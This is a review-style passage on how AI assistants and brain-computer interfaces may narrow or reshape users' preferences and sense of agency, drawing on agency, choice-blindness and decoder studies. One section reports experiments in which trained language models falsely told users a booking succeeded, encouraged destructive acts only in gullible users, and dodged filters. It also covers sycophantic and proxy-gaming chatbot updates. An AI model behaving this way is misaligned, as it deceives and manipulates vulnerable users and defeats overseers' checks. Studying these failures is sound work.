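### Narrowing without any change in taste

An assistant can also narrow a person's choices without planning ahead or first changing what she wants. The Pólya urn is a simple model of this. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Suppose red stands for a joking reply and blue for a serious one, and the assistant offers whichever kind it draws. The user likes both equally, so she accepts, which makes the assistant more likely to offer that kind again.

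The first reply is a joke with probability 1/2. If it is, the second is a joke with probability 2/3, and after two jokes the third is a joke with probability 3/4. The chance of three jokes in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what a fair coin would give. Exactly two jokes, exactly one and none also have a probability of 1/4 each. Every possible split between jokes and serious replies is equally likely, however many replies there are. After 1,000 replies, there is about a one in five chance that more than 90 percent are of one kind, with jokes and serious replies equally likely to be the majority. The process starts even and favours neither option, as a fair coin does, but a fair coin would practically never give such an uneven result.

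The user's record would then look like strong evidence of a preference she never had, and she might also come to have it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Users with such preferences are also the least likely to reject what the assistant offers.

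The urn model exaggerates the danger for people with firm tastes, since real users can refuse an option. Designers can also weaken the effect by making each acceptance count for less. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour instead of one, the chance that either option makes up more than 90 percent of the balls in the long run drops below one in 100,000.

Now suppose many people use the same assistant. If each person has a separate urn, each gets a narrower range of replies, but the population stays varied because some people end up with jokes and others with serious replies. If they all share one urn, chance events among the first few users determine what everyone gets later. Brain foundation models learn from many people's recordings, and language models from many people's sentences, so both are closer to the shared urn.

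Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, warn that future implants for people without a medical need could lead to a "mental monoculture". They worry that the training data would probably not cover the full range of ways in which people think, and that the algorithms might work best for certain patterns of thought, languages or cultures. Users would adapt to what the device handled well, perhaps because they would fall behind economically if they didn't, and the habit could spread to the rest of their thinking. Gordon and Seth acknowledge that people who learn a second language don't lose their first, which is a reason to doubt this would happen. They are not fully reassured, because a language learner usually knows that she is taking on a new way of representing the world, whereas an implant user might not notice.

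The evidence for convergence comes from ordinary software. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, and that generative AI improved individuals' creative work but reduced variety across the group. Too few people have implants yet to measure such an effect among them. If a user could not otherwise speak intelligibly, even a somewhat standardised voice adds to the variety of what other people hear.

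### What language models learned from users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real training would produce the kind of strategy in the invented example. It used small language models that had already had safety training, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers retrained the model on the good and bad ratings, and repeated the process for several rounds.

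Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as use drugs or steal, and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

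Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2 percent of the simulated users did. The model picked up on cues in the users' descriptions, such as signs that someone was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else proper advice, so an average over all users would have hidden the problem. The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

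Two countermeasures had limited success. Adding safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

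These experiments are now dated. They used small models and simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce manipulative strategies when the feedback rewards them, but they provide much less evidence of how often real users give such feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, similar experiment on real users of Meta's chatbot, who attach a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1 percent of its messages. Meta first trained a model to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had observed. Meta then trained new versions to earn hearts as well as scores for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28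 percent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its messages, up from 0.72 percent, and sometimes kept saying it, apparently because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

A needless goodbye is hardly manipulation, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's preferences had changed. It is still instructive because the proxy predicted users' reactions very well for chatbots that had not been trained to increase it, but began to fail once a chatbot was trained to do so.

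OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the shift, although OpenAI made several other changes at the same time. Users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout.

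OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This longer horizon could catch flattery that users come to regret, as with clickbait. But it would also reward any lasting change that made users easier to satisfy, as in the invented example.

Researchers have continued to train models against simulated people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models trained to win over simulated audiences gained sales, votes and engagement, but deception and disinformation also increased. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator, trained on large-scale engagement logs, that predicts how a user will react, including their comments. Its predictions improved as the history it drew on grew from 10 past engagements to 150. Another model then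 trains against the simulator. With a good enough simulator of one person, a system could learn how to influence her before speaking to her, and she would have no chance to object while it was learning.

### When the reward comes from the brain

People choose to leave a heart, but researchers have begun to use an involuntary signal, the error-related potential, as a reward. This is a change in the EEG that occurs when a person perceives that something has gone wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles, using recordings from 12 people who had watched robots behave unexpectedly. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that a stretch of EEG contained an error signal. The arm received a reward of 1 − *p*, combined with signals from the task itself, such as success or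 a collision.

The arm learned roughly as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-designed reward, even though the decoder was only slightly better than chance for some participants. The signal might also convey preferences that people don't think to mention, such as wanting the arm to keep its distance from other objects, even on a longer route. But Kim replayed existing recordings, so none of the 12 people was reacting to the arm that learned from them. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning in a similar task, with results that depended on the weight given to the brain signal.

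A system that measured its reward from the user's brain every second would get 3,600 scores an hour, whereas Meta's chatbot gets about one heart per thousand messages. It could therefore learn much faster what works on a particular person. The user couldn't protest by withholding the signal, which would arrive within a second, before she had time to reflect. The brain of Frankfurt's unwilling addict might register the drug as a success well before he could tell anyone that he wished he hadn't taken it. A system that learned from his brain signal would serve the desire he wants to be rid of.

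Error-related potentials reflect a perceived error, often something unexpected, which is not the same as disapproval. The woman in the invented example might stop producing them once she expected stock phrases, even if she still disliked the phrases. A system could then receive nearly full reward just by being predictable.

Stimulation can make an assistant's optimisation work against a person's values more directly. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* (Chandra, Ramaprasad and Rangaswamy, 2026) discusses closed-loop psychiatric devices that track neural markers of symptoms. Such a device can alter the same signal that is used to measure its success. If stimulation suppressed the marker but left the patient feeling just as bad, the device would record a good result, and only her own report would reveal the failure.

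A system can even optimise for brain responses without measuring anyone's brain while it runs. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains a model to predict the brain's response from images of a driving scene, and uses the prediction as part of the reward for a self-driving system. This is practical because nobody has to wear an EEG cap while the car drives, but the car is then optimising a prediction of a brain signal that was itself a proxy for what people want.

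A neural signal might still track welfare better than clicks do. Clicks and ratings are poor guides, since people sometimes approve of conversations that weaken their own judgement. An involuntary signal is harder to fake, and it could be the only practical way for someone with paralysis to give frequent feedback, because every deliberate rating takes effort. With a signal that reliably picked up distress or regret, OpenAI might well have noticed the problem with its flattering update sooner than it did from thumbs-up ratings. These reasons support measuring such signals more strongly than training on them, since Meta's hearts also tracked what they were meant to until the company optimised for them. To show that a neural reward was safe, researchers would have to test it on a system already trained to increase it, and compare the results with what users said later, after reflection.

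A second objection is that most decoders don't learn from rewards like these. In *Motor somatotopy impacts imagery strategy success in human intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, participants imagined following a moving cursor, and the researchers judged the decoder by how closely its predicted velocities matched the real ones. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* measures cursor control by how much information the user can transmit, and reports 2.90 bits per second. A decoder trained to match a movement that the researchers set in advance doesn't score better by changing what the user wants. The objection is largely right about decoders, but it doesn't cover an AI added on top of the decoder to suggest words or complete actions, and firms may give that AI quite a different objective.

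Such an AI could cause harm even if it didn't plan far ahead. Williams and colleagues found manipulation in conversations only one or two turns long. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not noticeably increase. The urn process involves no planning at all. A speech system that regularly retrained on the sentences its user had accepted could narrow her speech even if its only objective was accuracy.

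### Changing the objective

Changing the assistant's objective may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Three are based on the person's initial, current and final preferences, and the table lists the other five. Its third column applies each of these five to the invented example, assuming the woman's values would have stayed the same without the assistant.

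| Objective | What the system maximises | Result in the invented example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Approval by the values she would have had without the AI | Matches her phrasing | Gives up on helping her values improve |
| Constrained current approval | Current approval, provided her values develop as they would have without the AI | Matches her phrasing, if doing so leaves her values alone | May allow hardly any action |
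| Myopic | Approval in the next period only | Matches her phrasing, 5 points against 2 | Favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged values | Approval by one set of values that the designers treat as correct | Depends on which set they pick | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | No single total. It allows only behaviour that every version of her rates at least as highly as having no AI, then rules out options that are worse for some version and better for none | May allow nudging | Often allows only inaction |

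Three of these objectives compare the AI with a world in which it does nothing, which is an awkward baseline for an implant that restores speech. A woman who can talk again may start to want things she had given up on, such as arguing with her brother or going back to work. The constrained objective would count this change as influence and forbid it, even though reviving those desires is among the best things the device could do for her.

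The same baseline can make ParetoUD too lenient, although Kanwal and Tran criticise it for being so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. If having no implant is worth 0 to the woman in the example, the nudging plan passes the comparison even by her original values, because 11 is more than 0. The rest of the test may not exclude the plan either, since the changed woman may prefer the nudged life to any alternative. A fairer baseline would be the same implant with its suggestions switched off. If her original values rated that at even 2 points a period, it would total 20 points, and nudging, with 11, would fail.

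Han and colleagues suggest a more modest fix, rewarding hearts only when a separate helpfulness score is already high. This would probably remove the pointless goodbyes, but it would not help if the system had changed what the user found helpful.

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. One limits conflict between her momentary wants and her lasting values. Another limits regret, measured by how much she would prefer some readily available alternative when she looks back at the end. Neither would have protected Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, who felt no conflict or regret. The regret test brings back the problem with final preferences, because it relies on the preferences a person ends up with, and a system can pass it by changing them.

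Most of the protection would therefore have to come from a further proposed limit on how much the system may shift a person's preferences. Someone would have to set that limit and measure the shift, perhaps under a legal duty of loyalty to the user. The limit should apply to the total shift from a record of the person's values made before the assistant was switched on, because a limit on each week's change would still let small shifts add up.

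## Experiments on whether people can tell who acted

A user can object to an assistant's influence only if she notices it. Psychologists have mostly studied the simpler ability to tell whether one caused a movement on a screen or of one's own hand. In the laboratory, researchers can set how much control people have and compare it with how much control they feel they have.

### How researchers measure felt control

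In the direct method, participants say after each movement whether they felt in control, or rate the feeling on a scale. The answers are easy to interpret, though some people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, or confuse causing a movement with being pleased by it.

In the indirect method, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. As Caspar, De Beir and colleagues explain in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021), people usually judge the gap to be shorter when they meant to press the key than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain. Psychologists call this intentional binding and have treated shorter estimates as a sign that people feel more in control. Participants don't know what their estimates reveal, so the estimates are hard to fake.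 But Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024), in *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation*, review evidence that people also give shorter estimates when they watch a replay of their own earlier action. Shorter estimates may only reflect a belief that the press caused the tone, whoever pressed the key.

The most widely used explanation of the feeling that an act is one's own is the comparator model. In this model, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of that command to predict what the person will sense, then compares the prediction with what happens. A pianist who presses a key expects a certain pressure on her fingertip and a certain note. The act feels like hers if both arrive on time, and less so if the note is late or wrong.

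Rival accounts give more weight to what happens after the action, proposing that people infer they caused an event because it fits what they were trying to do. If felt control depends mainly on whether the outcome fits the goal, an AI device that reached the goal by itself could leave the user feeling that she had done it.

### When a correction feels like control

BCIs let researchers test these accounts separately, because the cursor's movement need not match the brain activity behind it. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) tested 15 healthy people wearing EEG caps. An arrow told each participant to imagine clenching the left or right hand, and a decoder moved a cursor to the side it detected. After every trial, participants said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

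With an unaltered cursor, the first eight participants reported feeling in control on 84 percent of trials. This fell to 58 percent when the cursor followed brain activity from 3.75 seconds earlier, and to between 20 and 34 percent, depending on the delay, when the researchers reversed the cursor's direction. In the other seven participants, delays of up to a second made no detectable difference. The decoder read people's imagery about equally well in every condition, so their brain activity was much the same even when their sense of control was very different.

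Evans and colleagues then looked at single trials and found that the best predictor of a yes was the share of time the cursor had moved in the direction of the arrow. Once that share reached about two thirds, participants were more likely to say yes than no, whether the cursor was normal, delayed or reversed. After the researchers accounted for the cursor's movement, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07 percent of the remaining variation in the answers.

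Evans and colleagues conclude that when altered feedback corrects a poorly controlled action, people can feel strongly in control, and the feeling can even increase as the alteration grows. Suppose the decoder reads a participant's imagery correctly for only 20 percent of a trial. A normal cursor would mostly go the wrong way, and she would probably deny having controlled it. A reversed cursor would go the right way for 80 percent of the trial, and she would probably say she had controlled it, although it was doing the opposite of what the decoder had read from her brain.

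In another condition, the cursor moved at random. Participants still felt in control on an average of 39 percent of these trials, with large differences between individuals. Here too, their sense of control depended on whether the cursor happened to go the right way.

The reversed cursor helped only by accident, and the arrow had set the goal. But an AI that nudges a drifting cursor towards the target has the same effect on what the user sees, and the experiment suggests she may well experience the result as her own work. This is mostly good news for people who depend on such help every day, because it need not feel alien. The result may be weaker in skilled users. EEG control is slow and unreliable, so these beginners had little to go on except the screen. Evans and colleagues suggest that the brain's own predictions may matter more after longer training.

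A similar effect occurs with ordinary movement. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, people in virtual reality traced a path or followed a moving target with one hand and saw a ball where they believed the hand to be. A delay in the display or a one-kilogram weight on the wrist disturbed their movements. Their sense of agency increased when the researchers displayed the ball halfway between where the hand was and where it should have been.

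### Control that participants never had

Other researchers gave participants no real control. In *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, van Acken (2012) told participants that they could make a virtual hand perform either of two gestures by imagining the movement. The hand followed a fixed program, so any control they felt was an illusion. In *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*, Vlek, van Acken and colleagues present two pilot experiments on such illusions and discuss their ethical and legal implications. They also consider the opposite error, automatism, in which a person causes an act without feeling that they did. Nancy Smith experienced something close to this when the piano keys seemed to press themselves.

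Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, ran a larger version with 36 people. They projected a virtual hand onto a table between each participant's own hands and told participants that an EEG cap would let them close it by imagining it closing. In fact, the cap did not control the hand, which closed after a cue on a random 80 percent of trials.

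Participants reported strong feelings of controlling and owning the virtual hand. Eight of them later repeated parts of the task knowing that the BCI was off, and their ratings of control were significantly lower. Bashford and Mehring also measured how much participants sweated when the virtual fingers appeared to break. They sweated more while they believed they were in control than before or after, when they knew they were not. Politeness towards the researchers is therefore unlikely to fully explain the participants' reports, though the sweat test measures ownership rather than control.

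The conditions favoured the illusion. The hand moved only after a cue, when participants had just been trying to move it, so they never saw it do something they had not attempted. A user whose device acted while she was resting would have an obvious clue that she had not caused the action.

Experiments that fake only part of a person's control are closer to what an AI assistant does. In *Effect of biased feedback on motor imagery learning in BCI-teleoperation system*, Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro (2014) had people operate a pair of humanlike robot hands by EEG and made their performance look better or worse than it was. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues, 2021) describes related work by Alimardani's group, in which participants who actually succeeded 80 percent of the time rated their control at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers raised the success rate to 90 percent by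 adding movements the participants hadn't produced, the rating rose to 4.6, a surprisingly large increase for one more success in ten.

Flattering feedback can also affect what people learn. In an experiment by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup that Ziadeh and colleagues review, it helped people who controlled a BCI poorly but made better performers worse. Hidden help might therefore benefit a beginner but spoil an expert's technique, without either of them knowing the cause.

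How much control people feel also depends on factors unrelated to the decoder. Ziadeh and colleagues had 22 people pop virtual balloons through a BCI, using either a lifelike hand or a pair of blocks. Performance was similar with both. After allowing for performance, they found that people felt more control when the object seemed to be part of their body. Expectations matter too. In *Placebo Brain Stimulation Affects Subjective but Not Neurocognitive Measures of Error Processing* (2020), van Elk, Groenendijk and Hoogeveen attached 57 people to an inactive brain stimulator and told them at different times that it would help, harm or not affect their performance. This changed participants' subjective reports but not the measures of how they processed errors. A manufacturer could presumably raise users' ratings of control with a more realistic hand or a manual that promises better performance.

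### What people can detect

Caspar and colleagues got a more encouraging result than the sham experiments by giving people real control of varying quality. In each of two studies, they asked 30 people to make a robotic hand press a key by imagining a hand movement. After each press, participants rated from 0 to 10 how closely the hand's movement had followed their will. Those with more accurate decoders felt more in control, even though nobody told them how accurate their decoders were. Accuracy accounted for only about 19 percent of the variation in ratings in the first study and 9 percent in the second. In the second study, accuracy improved slightly overnight, from 59 to 62 percent (guessing would give 50), but participants' ratings of control did not rise with it.

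This is compatible with what Evans and colleagues found. Caspar's robotic hand moved only when the decoder triggered it, so with a better decoder the hand moved at the right moments more often, and participants could have judged their control just by watching it. They could tell a good interface from a bad one, but the experiment did not test whether they could tell a good decoder from a bad one whose mistakes an assistant had hidden.

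In the first study, participants also pressed the key with their own hand. Their average estimate of the gap before the tone was the same for both hands, which might mean that acting through a BCI feels like ordinary action. However, neither study included presses that participants hadn't intended. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the estimates can establish, because people might have given shorter estimates for unintended presses too.

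The most detailed evidence from an implant comes from one man with tetraplegia, who already had two years' experience with his BCI. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues used 96 electrodes in his motor cortex to decode which of four hand movements he was attempting, then electrically stimulated his forearm to make his real hand perform it. A screen hid his arm and displayed a virtual one in its place. On some trials, the researchers made the real hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of what he had attempted, such as closing when he tried to open. They asked him each time whether he had generated the movement.

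He said yes every time when both his real hand and the virtual one did what he had attempted, and on 7.6 percent of trials when both did the opposite. When only one hand moved correctly, he said yes on 69 percent of trials if it was the real hand and 52 percent if it was the virtual one. He therefore relied somewhat more on what he felt than on what he saw, even though his injury had left him with little sensation. Vision may dominate, as it did in the EEG experiments, mainly when people have no bodily feedback to compare it with.

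An experienced user can thus detect a blatant reversal. It is less clear whether he would detect a helpful change, because every altered movement in this experiment went against both his command and his goal. Serino and colleagues never had the hand do what he wanted after the decoder had misread him, which would have matched the helpful correction in the cursor experiment.

They also found that once the stimulation had moved his hand, the activity in his motor cortex resembled the movement the hand had made more than the one he had attempted. When the hand did the opposite of what he attempted, the decoder's evidence for that opposite movement increased. If an AI moved a user's hand, a recording made afterwards could therefore make it look as if she had intended the movement. To establish what she had intended, investigators would need a recording of the activity from before the device acted.

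Brain activity before the movement also helps explain the man's feeling of control. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues reanalysed the trials in which he felt one movement and saw another (*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, 2025). In the half second before his hand moved, his motor cortex showed a rhythm of about eight cycles a second. The point this rhythm had reached in its cycle predicted whether he would say the movement was his, even when the feedback was the same. EEG recordings from healthy volunteers showed a related correlation.

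Bertoni and colleagues also asked the man to judge, by looking at a clock, when each movement happened. Relative to the true times, he placed movements he had started about a tenth of a second earlier than movements the stimulator made at random. Both results suggest that felt control depends partly on the brain's preparation for an act, as the comparator model implies, and not only on the outcome. So far the link with the rhythm is only a correlation. If it turned out to be causal and reliable, a device could use the rhythm to flag acts that its user might not recognise as hers. A less scrupulous designer could use it to make the device act when she would be most likely to accept the act as her own.

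### When the device moves first or does more

Some devices could act before the user does. A voluntary movement usually follows a readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that can begin up to two seconds earlier. Gehrke and colleagues built a system that detected this change and stimulated a forearm muscle, making the person's finger tap a touchscreen. They analysed results from ten people, who tapped unaided in one block, let the stimulator move their finger at unpredictable times in another, and used the detection system in the last.

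Participants reported the most control when they tapped unaided, less with the detection system, and the least when the stimulator moved them at unpredictable times. Their time estimates did not differ reliably between conditions. On average they underestimated the gap between tap and tone by 161 milliseconds when unaided, 162 with the system and 135 when the stimulator imposed the movement. This supports the suspicion that underestimating the gap is a poor sign of felt control, though an experiment with ten people could easily have missed a small difference.

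Participants gave the intermediate rating to a mixture of good and bad trials, so it doesn't mean that each assisted tap felt half voluntary. The system often missed an intention or fired at the wrong moment, and in some trials participants moved by themselves. Two people guessed that they and the system had acted together about 15 percent of the time. Participants reacted differently even to well-timed stimulation. One called it "more of a collective movement", while another felt excluded from the decision to tap.

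Timing seems to be crucial. Gehrke and colleagues describe an experiment by Kasahara and colleagues in which people tapped a target as soon as it appeared. Stimulation best preserved the sense of agency when it moved the finger about 80 milliseconds before the person would have moved it. Gehrke and colleagues also describe work showing that people can cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it begins. A device that waited for those last 200 milliseconds would only speed up an act already under way. A device that responded to the start of the readiness potential could carry out an act the user could still cancel, and she might not be able to prove that she would have canceled it.

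Most AI assistants do more than move a user's finger slightly early. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 healthy people, working in pairs, used robots to fetch food and drink in a simulated kitchen. Under assisted teleoperation, they steered the robot and selected objects with their eyes, and chose each action by EEG. Under shared autonomy, the robot drove itself to the destination they looked at. Under full automation, they chose a meal and a drink by EEG and the robot did the rest.

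| Result | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that completed the task | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average task time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Participants found full automation the least work and generally preferred it. The level of automation had a barely significant overall effect on how much control they felt (p = 0.046), and no two levels differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference between shared autonomy and full automation came closest to significance, with participants tending to feel more control under shared autonomy (p = 0.065). According to the paper's introduction, people rated assisted teleoperation significantly worse for agency, but the results do not support that.

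Cutting the time participants spent on commands from 250 seconds to 17 did not clearly reduce how much control they felt, but this does not show that there was no reduction. The sample was small, and the three conditions differed in more than how much the robot did. Full automation relied entirely on an EEG decoder that chose correctly between two options 59 percent of the time, while the other conditions also used much more dependable eye tracking. Some participants may have felt little control because the robot brought the wrong food, such as soup when they wanted pasta.

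The same paper cites clearer results from Berberian and colleagues, who found that people felt less control as automation increased, and from Collier and colleagues, who found the same with assistive robots even though the robots' help made tasks more successful. These findings seem to conflict with the cursor experiment, in which a correction increased felt control. The most likely explanation is that people can see a robot drive itself across a kitchen and know they didn't steer it, but can't see that a cursor is drifting less than it would without help. If so, assistance will preserve felt control best when it is slight and serves the user's existing goal, which is also when the user is least likely to know it is there.

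### Choices and thoughts

In nearly all these experiments, participants knew what they were trying to do, often because a researcher had just told them. An assistant that suggests replies can also affect what its user decides to say, so it matters whether people can tell what they chose and why.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, a researcher then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the researcher used sleight of hand to give them the rejected face instead. Participants detected at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they typically explained why they had preferred the face they had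 rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. With that help, participants detected 80 percent of the swaps. Choice blindness is therefore real, but careful questioning can greatly reduce it. In 2014, Johansson's group found that the swaps could also affect later choices. When people chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick the one they had originally rejected but had been given as their own choice. This small shift in preference began with a false report of what the person had wanted.

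A speech implant could produce such a report by accident. If a woman tries to say that she is "tired" of her treatment and the language model changes the word to "scared", she will probably notice. If it changes "unsure" to "worried", she may not correct it, answer her doctor's questions about the worry, and end up more worried than she was.

People can also make the opposite mistake and disown choices they made. For *Simulated Thought Insertion* (2016), Jay Olson and colleagues put 60 people in a fake brain scanner and asked them to think of arbitrary numbers. The machine appeared to read the participant's chosen number in one task and to influence the choice in another. The researchers created both impressions with magic tricks. Participants felt less control over their choices when they believed the machine was influencing them, and took longer to make them. Some described an unknown source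 directing them towards particular numbers. A second study by the same team replicated the main findings.

This complicates the case for warning users about manipulation. A user who has heard that her implant might influence her thoughts could start to doubt thoughts that are entirely her own, and asking her how those thoughts feel would not show whether the implant had influenced them.

The team's later paper, *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic* (2023), is even more relevant to the worry about AI and neural data. The researchers convinced 59 people that a sham machine could detect their deep-seated attitudes, then randomly told each one that their brain had responded positively or negatively to charity. About 80 percent offered explanations for the result. Participants' stated attitudes shifted toward the false feedback, but the amount they donated did not. It seems easier to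 change what people say about themselves than what they do, at least in one sitting.

### Being wrong about who acted and being wrong about why

Mistaking who moved a cursor is often harmless. A participant who took credit for a reversed cursor was wrong about how it reached the target, but it was still the target she was aiming for. In the invented example, the woman whose assistant accustomed her to stock phrases selects each phrase herself and knows that she does. A test of felt control would not detect a problem, because any mistake she makes is about why she now likes those phrases. A company could therefore show that its users feel fully in control without showing whether it had changed what they want.

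The cursor experiments give only indirect evidence about changes in preference. They suggest that a user may not notice when an assistant that corrects small errors begins to treat an unusual word or a change of mind as an error. The choice-blindness experiments give more direct evidence that people can misjudge their reasons, but few participants had any cause to care about the choices they were given.

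It is unclear whether people would make these errors more or less often outside the laboratory. Someone dictating a message to her doctor has more reason to check the words than someone comparing photographs of strangers, and she knows her own opinions on treatment better than she knows which of two faces she prefers. But the laboratory changes were often crude. A reversed cursor or a swapped photograph is much easier to spot than a slight bias in a decoder's choice of words, and most of what people do with a BCI each day, such as scrolling or choosing a song, is not important enough to check.

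Practice could also make people better or worse at telling who acted. Most participants were healthy people who used an EEG cap for an hour or two, while implant users have better signals and far more time to learn how their device behaves. The man whom Serino and colleagues studied was very good at rejecting reversed movements. But people also stop attending to a tool that works once they have used it for a long time, and none of these experiments varied an AI assistant's influence over months of daily life.

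In a better experiment, long-term implant users would agree in advance to occasional unannounced changes in how much the AI helps. The researchers would later show them a sample of their actions and sentences, ask which they recognised as theirs and why they had chosen them, and compare the answers with the device's log. To look for preference shifts, the researchers would have them repeat some of the choices with the assistance switched off. Too few people have implants for large group comparisons, but one regular user makes thousands of selections, and Serino and colleagues needed only about 840 trials to get clear results from one man.

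## Devices that read the brain while AI completes the action or sentence

A device that only records the brain cannot directly change what its user wants, because it sends nothing back into the brain. But AI can change what she appears to want by completing a sentence or movement differently from how she meant it. How much it can do this depends on how the software combines her brain signal with its predictions.

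### Weighing the signal against an expectation

A speech decoder typically gives each candidate word *w* a score and outputs the word that scores highest:

$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_{w}\;P(\text{signal}\mid w)\times P(w\mid\text{context})$$

Here $P(\text{signal}\mid w)$ is the probability of the recorded brain activity if the user were trying to say *w*. A language model supplies $P(w\mid\text{context})$, the probability of *w* given the conversation so far, before the software considers the signal.

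Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse asks a woman with a speech implant whether she is happy to continue a treatment, and she tries to say "no". Her brain signal favours "no" by 3 to 1, but the device's language model favours "yes" by 9 to 1 because most people say yes to such questions. Multiplying these odds gives "yes" a score of 9 and "no" a score of 3, so the device outputs "yes", with a probability of 9/12, or 75 percent. It would output "no" only if the signal favoured "no" by more than 9 to 1. A better recording that favoured "no" by 30 to 1, for example, would give it a probability of 30/39, or about 77 percent.

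AI thus has the most influence over users with the weakest signals. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) likewise write in their review, *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, that algorithms have to predict and reconstruct more of what users say when those users cannot control the relevant brain activity precisely.

This influence can grow even as accuracy improves. Suppose the woman answers 100 such questions, meaning "yes" 90 times and "no" ten times, and the language model assigns exactly those probabilities to the two words. If her signal points to the right word three times in four, a decoder using the signal alone would get about 75 answers right. Adding the language model raises this to 90, because the device now says "yes" every time. But it also loses all ten refusals, of which the signal alone would have conveyed seven or eight. A company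 that reported only average accuracy could present the change as a clear improvement.

Language models would help users with most sentences. Some researchers reviewed by van Stuijvenberg and colleagues argue that decoding from brain signals alone is still so unreliable that language models give users more say over their messages. The danger of a model overriding the user is greatest when an unusual answer matters a great deal, as a refusal of treatment does. Designers can reduce this danger by giving the model's prediction less weight. If the model favored one word 9 to 1 and the user's brain signal favored another 3 to 1, taking the square root of the model's odds would lower them to 3 to 1. The two words would then be equally likely, and the device could show both and let the user pick. The review also mentions a proposal to adjust this weight for each user.

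### A robot arm that finishes the movement

Movement decoders can also use expectations about where the user is trying to go. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a trial of an "AI copilot" with four participants, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. They wore EEG caps, and a decoder turned their brain activity into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. The copilot inferred the goal from these movements and helped the participant reach it.

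All four participants were significantly faster with AI at holding a cursor on targets and at moving four blocks with the arm. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with AI and could not finish without it. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the copilot improved his performance almost fourfold.

The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the paper on the trial, is less encouraging. It lists how often each participant moved a single block to its target.

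| Participant | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|
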